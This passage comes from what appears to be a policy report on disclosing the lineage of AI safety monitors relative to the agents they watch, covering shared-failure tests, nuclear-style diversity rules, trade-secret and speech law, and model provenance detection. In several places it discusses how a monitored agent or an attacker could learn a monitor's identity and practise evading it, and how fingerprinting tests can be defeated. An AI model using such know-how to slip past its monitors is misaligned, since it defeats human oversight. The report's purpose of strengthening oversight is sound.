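This figure doesn't cover a kind of misconduct that was missing from the test. If that kind made up 10% of real violations and the monitor missed all of it, the true catch rate would be below 90%. Knowing that a monitor and an agent have the same base model doesn't reveal what they both overlook, but it is a reason to suspect that they both overlook something. A company can usually disclose this lineage in a few minutes.

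Knowing a monitor's lineage also helps evaluators design the test. If a company has an AI model write the attacks, and that model is closely related to the monitor, the attacks may leave out the kinds the monitor would miss. An evaluator who knows how the models are related can ask someone else to write them. Reporting lineage is therefore worthwhile, mainly for planning and interpreting tests. On its own, a lineage report is weak evidence that a monitor is good or bad.

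### Measuring how the pair fails together

A stronger rule could require a company to test whether its monitor is unusually bad at catching the agent it is related to. An ordinary catch rate can't show this, because a low figure could also mean that the monitor is weak or that the violations are hard to notice. A better test would use a second, unrelated monitor and a second, unrelated agent. Let m be the related monitor's catch rate and u the unrelated monitor's, on violations by the company's own agent (A) and by the other agent (B). The shared-failure gap is

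gap = (u_A − m_A) − (u_B − m_B)

Suppose the related monitor catches 70% of its own agent's violations and 90% of the other agent's, while the unrelated monitor catches 80% and 85%. The gap is (80 − 70) − (85 − 90) = 15 percentage points. This calculation removes differences in the monitors' general ability. It also removes differences in how hard the two sets of violations are to spot, as long as those differences affect both monitors equally.

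Measuring this gap to within five points would take roughly 900 violations by each agent, or somewhat fewer if the two monitors tend to catch the same ones. Real violations are too rare for that, so the company would have to provoke or invent most of them. This weakens the test, because an agent that is told to steal a password may behave differently from one that uses someone else's password without treating that as wrong.

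Reviewing so much material is also expensive. GovAI reports that when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they used about $400,000 in API credits (payments for the use of AI models) and covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. A routine test should cost less, but a small firm couldn't afford a review on that scale.

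Results would also go out of date. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company would have to repeat the test after a major change to either model.

The easiest way to game the test would be to use violations so blatant that both monitors catch them all, which makes the gap zero. A company could also run several tests and report only the one with the smallest gap. To prevent this, the company could file its test plan, including the exact model versions, with the regulator beforehand. An outside evaluator could also write some of the violations and keep them secret until the test.

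### Adding an unrelated check

The nuclear industry has long dealt with a similar problem. A reactor's protection system has several channels that back each other up, but if they all run the same software, one bug can disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to the review guidance of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the concern dates back to at least 1969.

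The NRC's 1993 policy on digital systems had four points, according to an NRC presentation. Applicants had to assess whether their safeguards were diverse enough and analyse each possible common-cause failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the policy required a different means of performing that function or another one. It also covered separate displays and controls for operators.

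The policy became more flexible over time. The NRC treated some of the more prescriptive parts as general guidance and decided case by case how practical they were. In April 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, sent the NRC a white paper on expanding the policy, with a cover letter by Campbell (2022), *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. The NRC's staff then proposed letting applicants use evidence about risk to justify their designs (Veil, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved the proposal with some edits in 2023.

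Under the NRC's revised wording, a plant needs a diverse backup only if a common-cause failure is significant for risk and the applicant hasn't shown that other measures are adequate. Such failures are rare, so it is hard to say how many accidents either version of the rule has prevented. But after about thirty years of experience, the NRC kept the duty to analyse common-cause failures and made the duty to add diversity depend on the results. It makes sense to require analysis first for AI monitors too, and diversity only if the results call for it, because nobody yet knows how often related monitors miss what unrelated ones would catch.

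The comparison has limits. A nuclear plant has a defined list of accidents to analyse and safety software that changes slowly, whereas AI agents can misbehave in ways that nobody has listed, and companies may update a monitor every week. A regulator that reviewed each update as carefully as the NRC reviews a reactor design could not keep up.

The main cost of a second monitor is running it, and a company can reduce this by checking only a sample. Suppose an agent repeats the same kind of violation 50 times and the related monitor misses it every time. If an unrelated monitor reviews a random 10% of transcripts and catches 60% of the violations it sees, it has a 6% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one of the 50 is

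1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that catches are independent, which is optimistic because a monitor that misses a violation once may well miss it every time. Sampling is also much less useful against a single act of sabotage, which this monitor would catch only 6% of the time. All transcripts from agents with access to model weights or security systems should therefore get a second review.

A company could satisfy a badly drafted rule with a second monitor that does nothing useful. It could buy the cheapest one available, or set the threshold so high that the monitor almost never raises a flag. To prevent this, the rule could require evidence that the second check catches something the first one misses. It shouldn't require the check to be a language model, since Yang found that simple rule-based checks added more to a Claude monitor than another language model did.

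A duty to use unrelated models could also make companies dependent on their competitors. A rival could raise its prices, withdraw the model or change it without warning. If most companies chose the same outside monitor, a single blind spot could affect them all. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that regulators could require diversity assessments where several organisations use AI to judge the same risks, and a similar requirement would make sense for monitors. A regulator with confidential lineage reports could do much of the assessment by counting how many companies use each monitor.

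### Banning related monitors

A ban on monitors related to the agent would exclude those most likely to share its blind spots, and a regulator could apply it without running any tests. But it could also remove the only monitor able to follow the agent's work. Large developers would lose the most, and the public would also be worse off if the replacements missed more violations. A broad ban might rule out activation probes, which work only on the model they were made for.

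Companies could avoid the ban without improving anything. They could rent a monitor from a supplier that doesn't name its base model, or call their existing monitor a "filter".

Auditors face outright bans on some relationships, which are workable partly because a client can usually hire another qualified firm. Similarly, people who use AI judges to grade chatbots can often choose among several capable ones. The evidence of favouritism is also stronger for judges than for monitors. A narrow ban could therefore be reasonable, such as a ban on using a company's own model as the only judge in a published comparison with its competitors.

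Another narrow ban could cover how a company uses a monitor. Given the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, a rule could bar companies from counting a model's rating of its own action as independent review unless the model gives the rating in a new conversation. Companies could comply at little cost.

The seven options would affect the three invented organisations in the sample lineage report differently:

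| Option | Large developer | Outside evaluator | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | Can keep Watcher's history private | Grades without knowing the judge's full history | Does nothing |
| Voluntary standard | Can leave out that Watcher graded the agent in training | Reports what it knows | Probably doesn't take part |
| Confidential report | Files a complete form from its training records | Passes the open questions to the company under test | Reports on Guard and marks the agent's history as undisclosed |
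| Public statement | Reports shared weights and training on outputs | Reports a common developer, with details missing | Reports "none found (incomplete)", which readers may take for "none" |
| Joint-failure test | Can afford it and has the transcripts | Regrades a sample with unrelated judges | Needs its supplier or a shared testing service |
| Unrelated check | Adds rules, or an open model on its own computers | Adds a second judge | Adds simple rules |
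| Ban | Has to replace Watcher | Has to replace its judge | Can't tell whether Guard is legal |

A ban would put the small firm in an especially awkward position, because its supplier won't say what the agent was made from. The firm could break the law and have no way to find out.

### A combined duty

A combined rule could follow the NRC's order, in which a company first describes and tests its system and adds a diverse check only if the results call for one:

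1. **Report.** A developer or evaluator that relies on an AI monitor or judge for a safety claim sends a lineage report, in confidence, to a regulator or accredited evaluator. It sends a new one whenever an answer changes.
2. **Publish.** If the safety claim is public, the class of relation appears next to it, together with the catch rate, the kind of attacks in the test and the share of agent activity that the monitor covers.
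3. **Test.** The company measures the shared-failure gap if the two models share weights or one trained on the other's outputs, and if the agent could do serious damage. It files the test plan in advance.
4. **Add a check.** If the gap is large, or the company can't run a convincing test, it adds an unrelated check of its own choice and shows that this check catches violations that the first monitor misses.

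Only the large developer would likely go through all four steps. The outside evaluator would file an incomplete report and regrade a sample of answers with another judge. The small firm would report what it knows about Guard. If its coding agent had access to anything dangerous, the firm could skip the expensive test and add simple rules.

Nobody can yet say how large a gap should trigger the fourth step. Ten percentage points might be a sensible starting value, but it would be a guess. The regulator could at first issue guidance and decide cases individually, as the NRC did with parts of its 1993 policy.

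A company might try to avoid the rule by never claiming that its monitor makes its agents safe. The rule could close this gap for large developers by also covering the summaries of internal risk that California already requires. A developer whose summary mentions monitoring would then have to attach the lineage report.

The rule would also fit how some evaluators already want to work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The claims about monitoring that monika_j and Hobbhahn suggest include that monitors cover all internal uses of agents, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that they are trusted. Lineage is relevant mainly to the last of these, so it would be one part of a larger assessment.

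The rule should also have a review date. After two years, the regulator could compare the shared-failure gaps for pairs of models that share weights, pairs that trained on each other's outputs and pairs that only have the same developer. It would also need tests of unrelated pairs, which it could commission itself. If related pairs shared no more failures than unrelated ones, the regulator could drop the lineage questions and keep the tests.

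## Trade secrets, security and legal exposure

A company that files a lineage report discloses information that a competitor, an attacker or an opponent in court might want. Each would want a different part of the report, so a rule can protect the sensitive answers without keeping the rest secret.

### What a report could give away

In the sample report, the large developer lists an unreleased base model by the code B17. Competitors can learn from this that another model exists, but not how capable it is or when it will go on sale. They already assume that every large developer is training new models, so the disclosure is mildly sensitive at most.

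The entries on teachers and datasets are more valuable to competitors, who could buy the same data or train their models with the same teacher. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in court that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The monitor's identity is useful to anyone who wants to avoid it. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the disguised versions of some harmful action. An attacker who can't practise has a 5% chance of getting past it on the first try. If the attacker knows that the monitor is a model anyone can rent, they can try 50 versions in private, and the chance that at least one gets through is

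1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This assumes that the misses are independent and that the attacker's copy has the same instructions as the real monitor, so the true figure would usually be lower. The attacker could also be the monitored agent. If a company names the monitor in a public document, later agents may learn about it from the web or their training data.

A report might also record that a company trained a model on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms of use. Competitors would learn little from this about building models, but the rival could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

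| Information | Who could exploit it | Sensitivity | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Competitors | Low to moderate | An internal code |
| Teachers, datasets and their shares | Competitors | High | The relation class, with names for the regulator only |
| The exact monitor | Attackers, including the agent | High if outsiders can use the same model, otherwise lower | The relation class, with the name for the regulator only |
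| Distillation from a rival | The rival, and governments | High for the company that did it | "Third-party teacher", with the name under legal protection |

Disclosing a relation class reveals far less than naming a dataset or a model. A pair of models can fit any combination of the first four classes, including none, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible answers, which carry at most 4 bits of information. Identifying one parent among 300,000 public models takes about 18 bits (log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18).

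Even a short answer like "same model" reveals which model the monitor uses if the agent's model is publicly known. The public version of the report could avoid this by combining "same model" and "shared weights" into one category.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it, as PPC Land explains in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has nearly the same test. In both places, a competitor may lawfully work out a secret by examining a product it has bought. For example, Cursor could hardly have claimed that the identity of its base model was a secret after outsiders recognised Kimi K2.5 inside Composer 2 and Cursor confirmed it.

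The name of an unusual dataset could well qualify as a trade secret, but the mere fact that a monitor shares weights with the agent it monitors probably wouldn't, because it's hard to see how a competitor would use it.

Trade-secret status doesn't excuse a company from reporting. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place any rule that, for reasons of public interest, requires companies to disclose secrets to authorities or even to the public. The law mainly protects the information after the company discloses it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, request only the data they strictly need, maintain adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need it. A European lineage report could rely on these protections as they stand. An evaluator hired by the developer would normally need a confidentiality agreement as well.

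In the US, more depends on the wording of each law. People can request government records under federal and state public-records laws, which exempt trade secrets, but what qualifies is open to argument. A lineage law should include its own exemption, as California's SB 53 does for summaries of internal risk.

### When publishing a secret becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. The Supreme Court's leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), was about data that pesticide makers gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. The outcome depended on what the law said when the company filed the data:

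| When the company filed | What the law said | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The agency must not publish designated trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | The agency may publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea considered a similar claim against an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires drug makers to report large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. The drug makers' trade association argued that any such release would be a taking. Both judges rejected this, mainly because Oregon law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest, so companies couldn't reasonably expect absolute secrecy. Koh, writing for the majority,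 added that a company could stop selling in Oregon if it valued its secrets more than those sales. The association had challenged every possible release at once, so a company could still win a case about a particular release.

A lineage law should therefore specify from the start which answers the government may publish. If lawmakers promised to keep the whole form secret and later changed their minds, the government might have to pay compensation for publishing the old reports. The Oregon case is an imperfect precedent for AI companies. The drug industry has been regulated for more than a century, and Oregon's drug makers get access to a market in return for reporting. A company that reports on agents it uses only internally gets no such benefit.

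### Free speech and xAI's lawsuit

A duty to report is also a duty to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts apply one of three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling purpose and a law that fits it closely. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, which covers much commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
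- **The most lenient test** is for factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which mustn't be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The dispute over AB 2013, California's law on training data, is the closest any court has come to applying these tests to lineage. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they used synthetic data. The list doesn't expressly include the name of the model that generated the synthetic data, so these summaries can reveal less about lineage than the EU's.

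xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its own data the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, according to PPC Land, but found xAI's complaint too abstract. xAI had written about AI companies in general without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive.

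*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives Bernal's reasoning on speech at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The judge wasn't convinced that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but left open whether the law requires more than it needs to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough to suspend the law. On vagueness, the list of topics seemed clear enough to Bernal at this stage.

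The ruling gives modest support to disclosure laws, since Bernal decided it on a thin record and xAI could come back with specifics. But Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, which makes xAI's argument harder. OpenAI's summary uses categories as broad as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, so a competitor would learn almost nothing from it, and an evaluator would learn almost nothing about lineage.

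xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the original case. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

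Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court's ruling could nullify AI transparency rules well beyond training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees a similar threat to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A group of AI researchers urged the court to uphold the California law, arguing that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Knowing a model's lineage similarly helps readers judge how far to trust a test result.

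The Supreme Court could also change the rules. The drug makers have asked it to hear the Oregon case, and xAI filed a brief supporting them. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the petition raises both the speech question and whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret.

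For now, a confidential lineage report looks easier to defend than a public one. Koh's opinion gave several reasons to treat reports to an agency more leniently than messages that companies must deliver to the public, though it upheld Oregon's law under intermediate scrutiny, as a regulation of commercial speech. But confidentiality alone isn't enough. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online companies to write confidential assessments of how their services might harm children.

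The information required on the form may matter more than who reads it. Bea dissented on the speech claim and would have struck down the duty to explain price increases, but accepted the duties to report prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market. An entry such as "Base model: B17" is a plain fact like these. A paragraph on why the company considers its monitor good enough is closer to the explanation that Bea objected to. That paragraph would be useful, but drafters should put the requirement for it in a separate clause, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest of the form in place.

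Requiring a company to disclose how a monitor is related to the system it monitors, next to the company's own safety claim, also has a reasonable legal basis if the claim helps sell a product. The disclosure gives buyers context for a claim the company chose to make, and this is close to the case of misleading advertisements, for which courts developed their most lenient test. A court might not treat a claim about agents used only inside the company as commercial speech at all, because those agents have no buyers.

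### Why companies that copied a rival stay silent

Large AI companies generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that broke these terms and admitted it on a lineage form would create evidence against itself.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique but objected to the scale of the companies' distillation and to the use of resellers to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

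The advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The error is a reason not to copy the advisory's lists into a lineage report as established fact, though it doesn't disprove the broader accusation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies over it.

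By mid-October 2026, the US had not used distillation as grounds for adding any of these companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). But the threat is believable because, according to Collins (2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*), the US nearly added DeepSeek to the list earlier that year over its alleged work for China's military and intelligence services. A Chinese developer that named an American model as its teacher would therefore risk sanctions as well as a lawsuit.

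This silence creates a gap in oversight. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If the allegation is true, a company that uses Claude Fable 5 to monitor a Kimi K3 agent is relying on a monitor whose data helped train the agent's model, even though the two models come from different companies in different countries. The company would be more likely to learn this from a cybersecurity advisory than from its supplier.

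The agencies' advice to American developers could make undisclosed teachers riskier. They recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less valuable. A model trained on those responses could pick up deliberately introduced errors, and a customer who later used it as a monitor would have no reason to look for them.

American companies can have the same reason not to disclose, on a smaller scale. A startup might train a monitor on a few thousand transcripts labelled by a rival's model. Whether that breaks the rival's terms could depend on whether a monitor used only in-house counts as a competing product. A careful lawyer would probably advise the startup not to name the rival's model on any form that didn't require it.

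### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish honest reporting. US aviation has had one for decades. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The law could bar regulators and rivals from using a company's lineage report as evidence of distillation, but still let them prove distillation with other evidence. This protection is much narrower than immunity for the distillation itself, which would let a company copy a rival's model and escape liability by disclosing the copying.

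Some invented numbers show how much difference the narrow version could make. Let A be what exposure would cost the company, q the chance that someone discovers the distillation anyway, and F the fine for a false report. Suppose that an unprotected report leads to certain exposure. Honesty is then cheaper than silence if

A < q(A + F)

With A at $10 million and q at 20%, the fine has to exceed $40 million. With a safe harbour, an honest report adds only a small chance ℓ that the information leaks, so the condition becomes

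(q + ℓ)A < q(A + F), which simplifies to ℓA < qF

If ℓ is 5 percentage points, a fine of just over $2.5 million is enough. A safe harbour therefore makes modest fines workable, as long as there is some chance of discovery.

The law would probably work best for companies like the startup with the labelled transcripts, but it would do little for the six Chinese developers. No American statute can bind Chinese authorities, and a developer facing sanctions would have little reason to trust the promise. The law would also have to bind the agencies that impose sanctions, and those agencies may refuse to ignore evidence that reaches them. Customers would have to keep writing "not disclosed by the supplier" for those developers' models.

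### Ways to protect the sensitive answers

Disclosing the class of relation, such as "trained on outputs", instead of the models' names protects almost everything a competitor would want to know. But readers then can't tell which model was the teacher, test that particular pair of models, or notice that ten companies rely on the same monitor. Classes are therefore suitable for the public version, but a regulator needs more detail.

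Tiered reporting solves much of this by giving each reader a different version. The public sees the class, an accredited evaluator sees the names of the models it is testing, and the regulator sees everything. Of the available designs, this one weakens oversight the least, because a regulator with the power to ask questions has the full answers before anything goes wrong. Customers and independent researchers, however, cannot check those answers themselves.

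Companies can also abuse the secret tier. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon's agency. According to their trade association, the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. The agency had released none of this information by the 2025 ruling. Many of the claims may be valid, but no agency could examine so many carefully. A lineage law could reduce the problem by listing the answers that a company can never call secret, starting with the relation class. For other answers, it could copy SB 53, which requires developers that redact a published document to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

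A regulator with full reports could also compare them on companies' behalf. The small firm in the sample report doesn't know what its rented agent was made from, and the supplier won't say. If the supplier told the regulator and the firm filed its own report on Guard, the regulator could tell the firm how the two are related in a single line, such as "trained on outputs", without revealing the supplier's base model. But one office would then hold records of the lineage of most major models, making it an attractive target for spies and thieves.

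Companies that don't trust anyone with the names could use a sealed commitment. The company writes its report m, adds a long random string r, and publishes only the hash

c = H(r, m)

After an incident, the company reveals the random string r and the report m, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the report since filing it. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider who knew everything in the report except one model name could try 300,000 candidates and find the one that produced the published hash in less than a second.

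A sealed report loses most of its preventive value, because nobody can ask for a second monitor on the basis of a report they can't read. If a monitor shares a blind spot with its agent, the company may also never notice the incident that was supposed to unseal the report. The regulator could also open a random sample of reports every year, which would help somewhat. Sealing makes most sense as an addition to a publicly disclosed relation class, for details such as the exact proportions of training data.

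On-site inspection keeps the records inside the company. An inspector reads them on the company's computers and leaves with only a conclusion, such as the relation class and whether the records support it. This suits the most sensitive cases, including unreleased models and monitors that guard access to model weights. The inspector can also ask engineers about unclear entries, which isn't possible with a form.

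But inspectors are scarce, and one who can't take notes away will struggle to compare companies or notice that a supplier gave two customers different answers. Inspectors' findings also go out of date quickly. If a company updates its monitor every week and an inspector comes once a quarter, the monitor will go through about 13 versions between visits, so the company would still need its dated log.

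## Checking whether a lineage report is true

A company may report that its monitor and agent are unrelated when they aren't. It could be lying, or it could have trusted a supplier that didn't disclose its base model. Cursor, for example, left out the base model when it launched Composer 2. How well an inspector can check the claim depends on their access to the models' weights, the models' answers or the company's records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that tools for tracing a model's origins are often informative even though people can circumvent them.

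### With the weights

The most reliable tests compare the two models' weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the models began training from independent random weights. Strong evidence against it means the models share weights somewhere in their history.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them. Unit 500 in a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 500 in its base model, while its closest match in an unrelated model could be any unit. The test has four steps:

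1. For one layer, calculate how similar each unit's weights in the first model are to each unit's weights in the second.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity. Let π(i) be the partner of unit i.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, where h is the number of units: r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of so orderly a pairing if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all layers.

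If a layer had only five units and the last two swapped places, r would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models, r is close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the values were too small for the software to represent. One of the four, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. An inspector who used the usual cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly flag 5% of unrelated pairs, but a cut-off of one in a million would still have caught these descendants.

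A dishonest company could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In these models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle that preserves the model's answers should have to move both sets together. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and measures whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in Llama 3.2 3B. It no longer gives exact p-values, but its results for the 141 independent model pairs were distributed roughly as p-values should be. It still detected the relation after the researchers replaced and retrained a main component of a layer.

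Later work has mostly made weight tests faster and harder to fool. *Training Leaves Traces* describes a test that scores close relatives near 1 and unrelated models near 0. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more extra training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same or nearly the same design all scored below 0.001. Shuffling the units didn't change the score, although it removed about 95% of the signal from a simple comparison of weights. But *Training Leaves Traces* also describes a successful attack on small test networks. Lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced performance by only 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

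Some other fingerprints produce many false matches. They compare models' internal activity on the same inputs and treat high similarity as a sign of shared origin. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on 672 pairs of unrelated models. At the usual threshold, one method flagged every pair as related, and the other two flagged 98% and 71%. This is partly because the similarity measure gives inflated scores when there are few samples and many dimensions. Under those conditions, it gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1. After the researchers corrected for this, unrelated models still scored 0.69 on average, probably because training on similar text leads models to organise information in similar ways.

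Tang, Wu and colleagues instead propose comparing how much each layer changes the model's internal state. Their method separated all 98 related pairs of models from the 672 unrelated ones. The pairs came from only seven model families, so the method needs testing on others before a regulator relies on it.

### With queries only

Outside evaluators often can't get the weights and have to judge from a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a model g descends from a model f. They compare how often the two agree with how often g agrees with control models that are known not to be its ancestors:

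1. Write T unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Record the next token from each model, and let μ be the share of sentences on which f and g choose the same one.
3. Calculate the same share, μᵢ, for g and each control model.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ is no higher than μᵢ.

The usual statistic for comparing two proportions is

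z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / T)

where p̄ is the average of μ and μᵢ. With 3,000 sentences, agreement of 50% with f and 40% with a control gives z ≈ 7.8, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. Agreement of 42% and 40% gives z ≈ 1.6, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The test reports a relation only if g agrees significantly more with f than with every control. Nikolić and colleagues tighten the cut-offs to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005.

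They tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. When they didn't name a suspected parent in advance, 90% to 95% of the relations the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. When they did name one, it found about the same share of real relations, and nearly every relation it reported was real. But at least half of the named parents in that experiment were correct and the wrong ones were picked at random, so the test would do worse where few pairs are related or many models resemble each other.

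The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relations in the more varied of two benchmarks were real. A coding model will agree more with another coding model than with four general chatbots. Nikolić and colleagues found that adding more sentences produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64% of sentences, compared with 33% for an average pair.

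These benchmarks contain pairs of parent and child models, but an agent and its monitor may also be siblings, fine-tuned from the same base model. If the company can provide the base model, an inspector should test both the agent and the monitor against it.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) improves on this method by choosing better questions. It selects multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly and confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. CAPA measures something similar, but *Stemma* uses the shared mistakes as evidence of descent. On 40 such questions, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave the same answer as its base model 39 times, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B matched that base model 10 times. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

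Across 770 pairs, this method found 87.8% of the related ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It found 93.5% in a second experiment that varied how the models were deployed, for example with different prompts. Zhang and colleagues needed the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions. They also assumed nobody was trying to evade the test, but a company that recognised the questions could make its monitor answer them differently.

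They also counted Qwen3 1.7B as unrelated to Qwen 2.5 7B because neither descends from the other, although Alibaba made both. Passing this test is therefore evidence against shared weights, but it doesn't rule out a common developer or training data. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that instead returns a list of all likely source models at a chosen confidence level. Such a list could help a company support its claim that a particular model was not a source.

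### When one model learned from another's outputs

Distillation is much harder to detect, because a student can learn from a teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights. *Training Leaves Traces* reports an experiment with small GPT-2 models in which distilled students scored 0.002 on average, about the same as the 0.003 for unrelated models.

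Researchers therefore look for traces in what the student finds likely. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student S with an earlier version of it, R. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and calculate, for each teacher,

score = average of (ℓ_R − ℓ_S)

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token on an answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. A high score means that the later version finds this teacher's answers much more likely than the earlier version did. If one teacher's score is clearly ahead of the others, it probably supplied the training data.

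The comparison with an earlier version is essential. Without it, the same measure never identified the teacher when the teacher was Qwen3 8B or GPT-oss-120B. With it, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 students in their main experiment. But an inspector usually doesn't know whether any of the candidates was the teacher, and that question is harder:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
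| Choosing the teacher from four candidates, when one of them is the teacher | 19 of 19 correct |
| Deciding that distillation took place, with the teacher among the candidates | 13 of 19 detected |
| Naming a wrong teacher when the real one is missing, after calibrating on the same teachers | 0 of 19 |
| Naming a wrong teacher when the real one is missing, after calibrating only on other teachers | 5 of 19 |

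All six missed students had learned from Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the other two teachers, this model doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, so it seems to leave a fainter trace. Overall accuracy fell from 83% to 61% when the threshold was set using only other teachers, compared with 50% for guessing.

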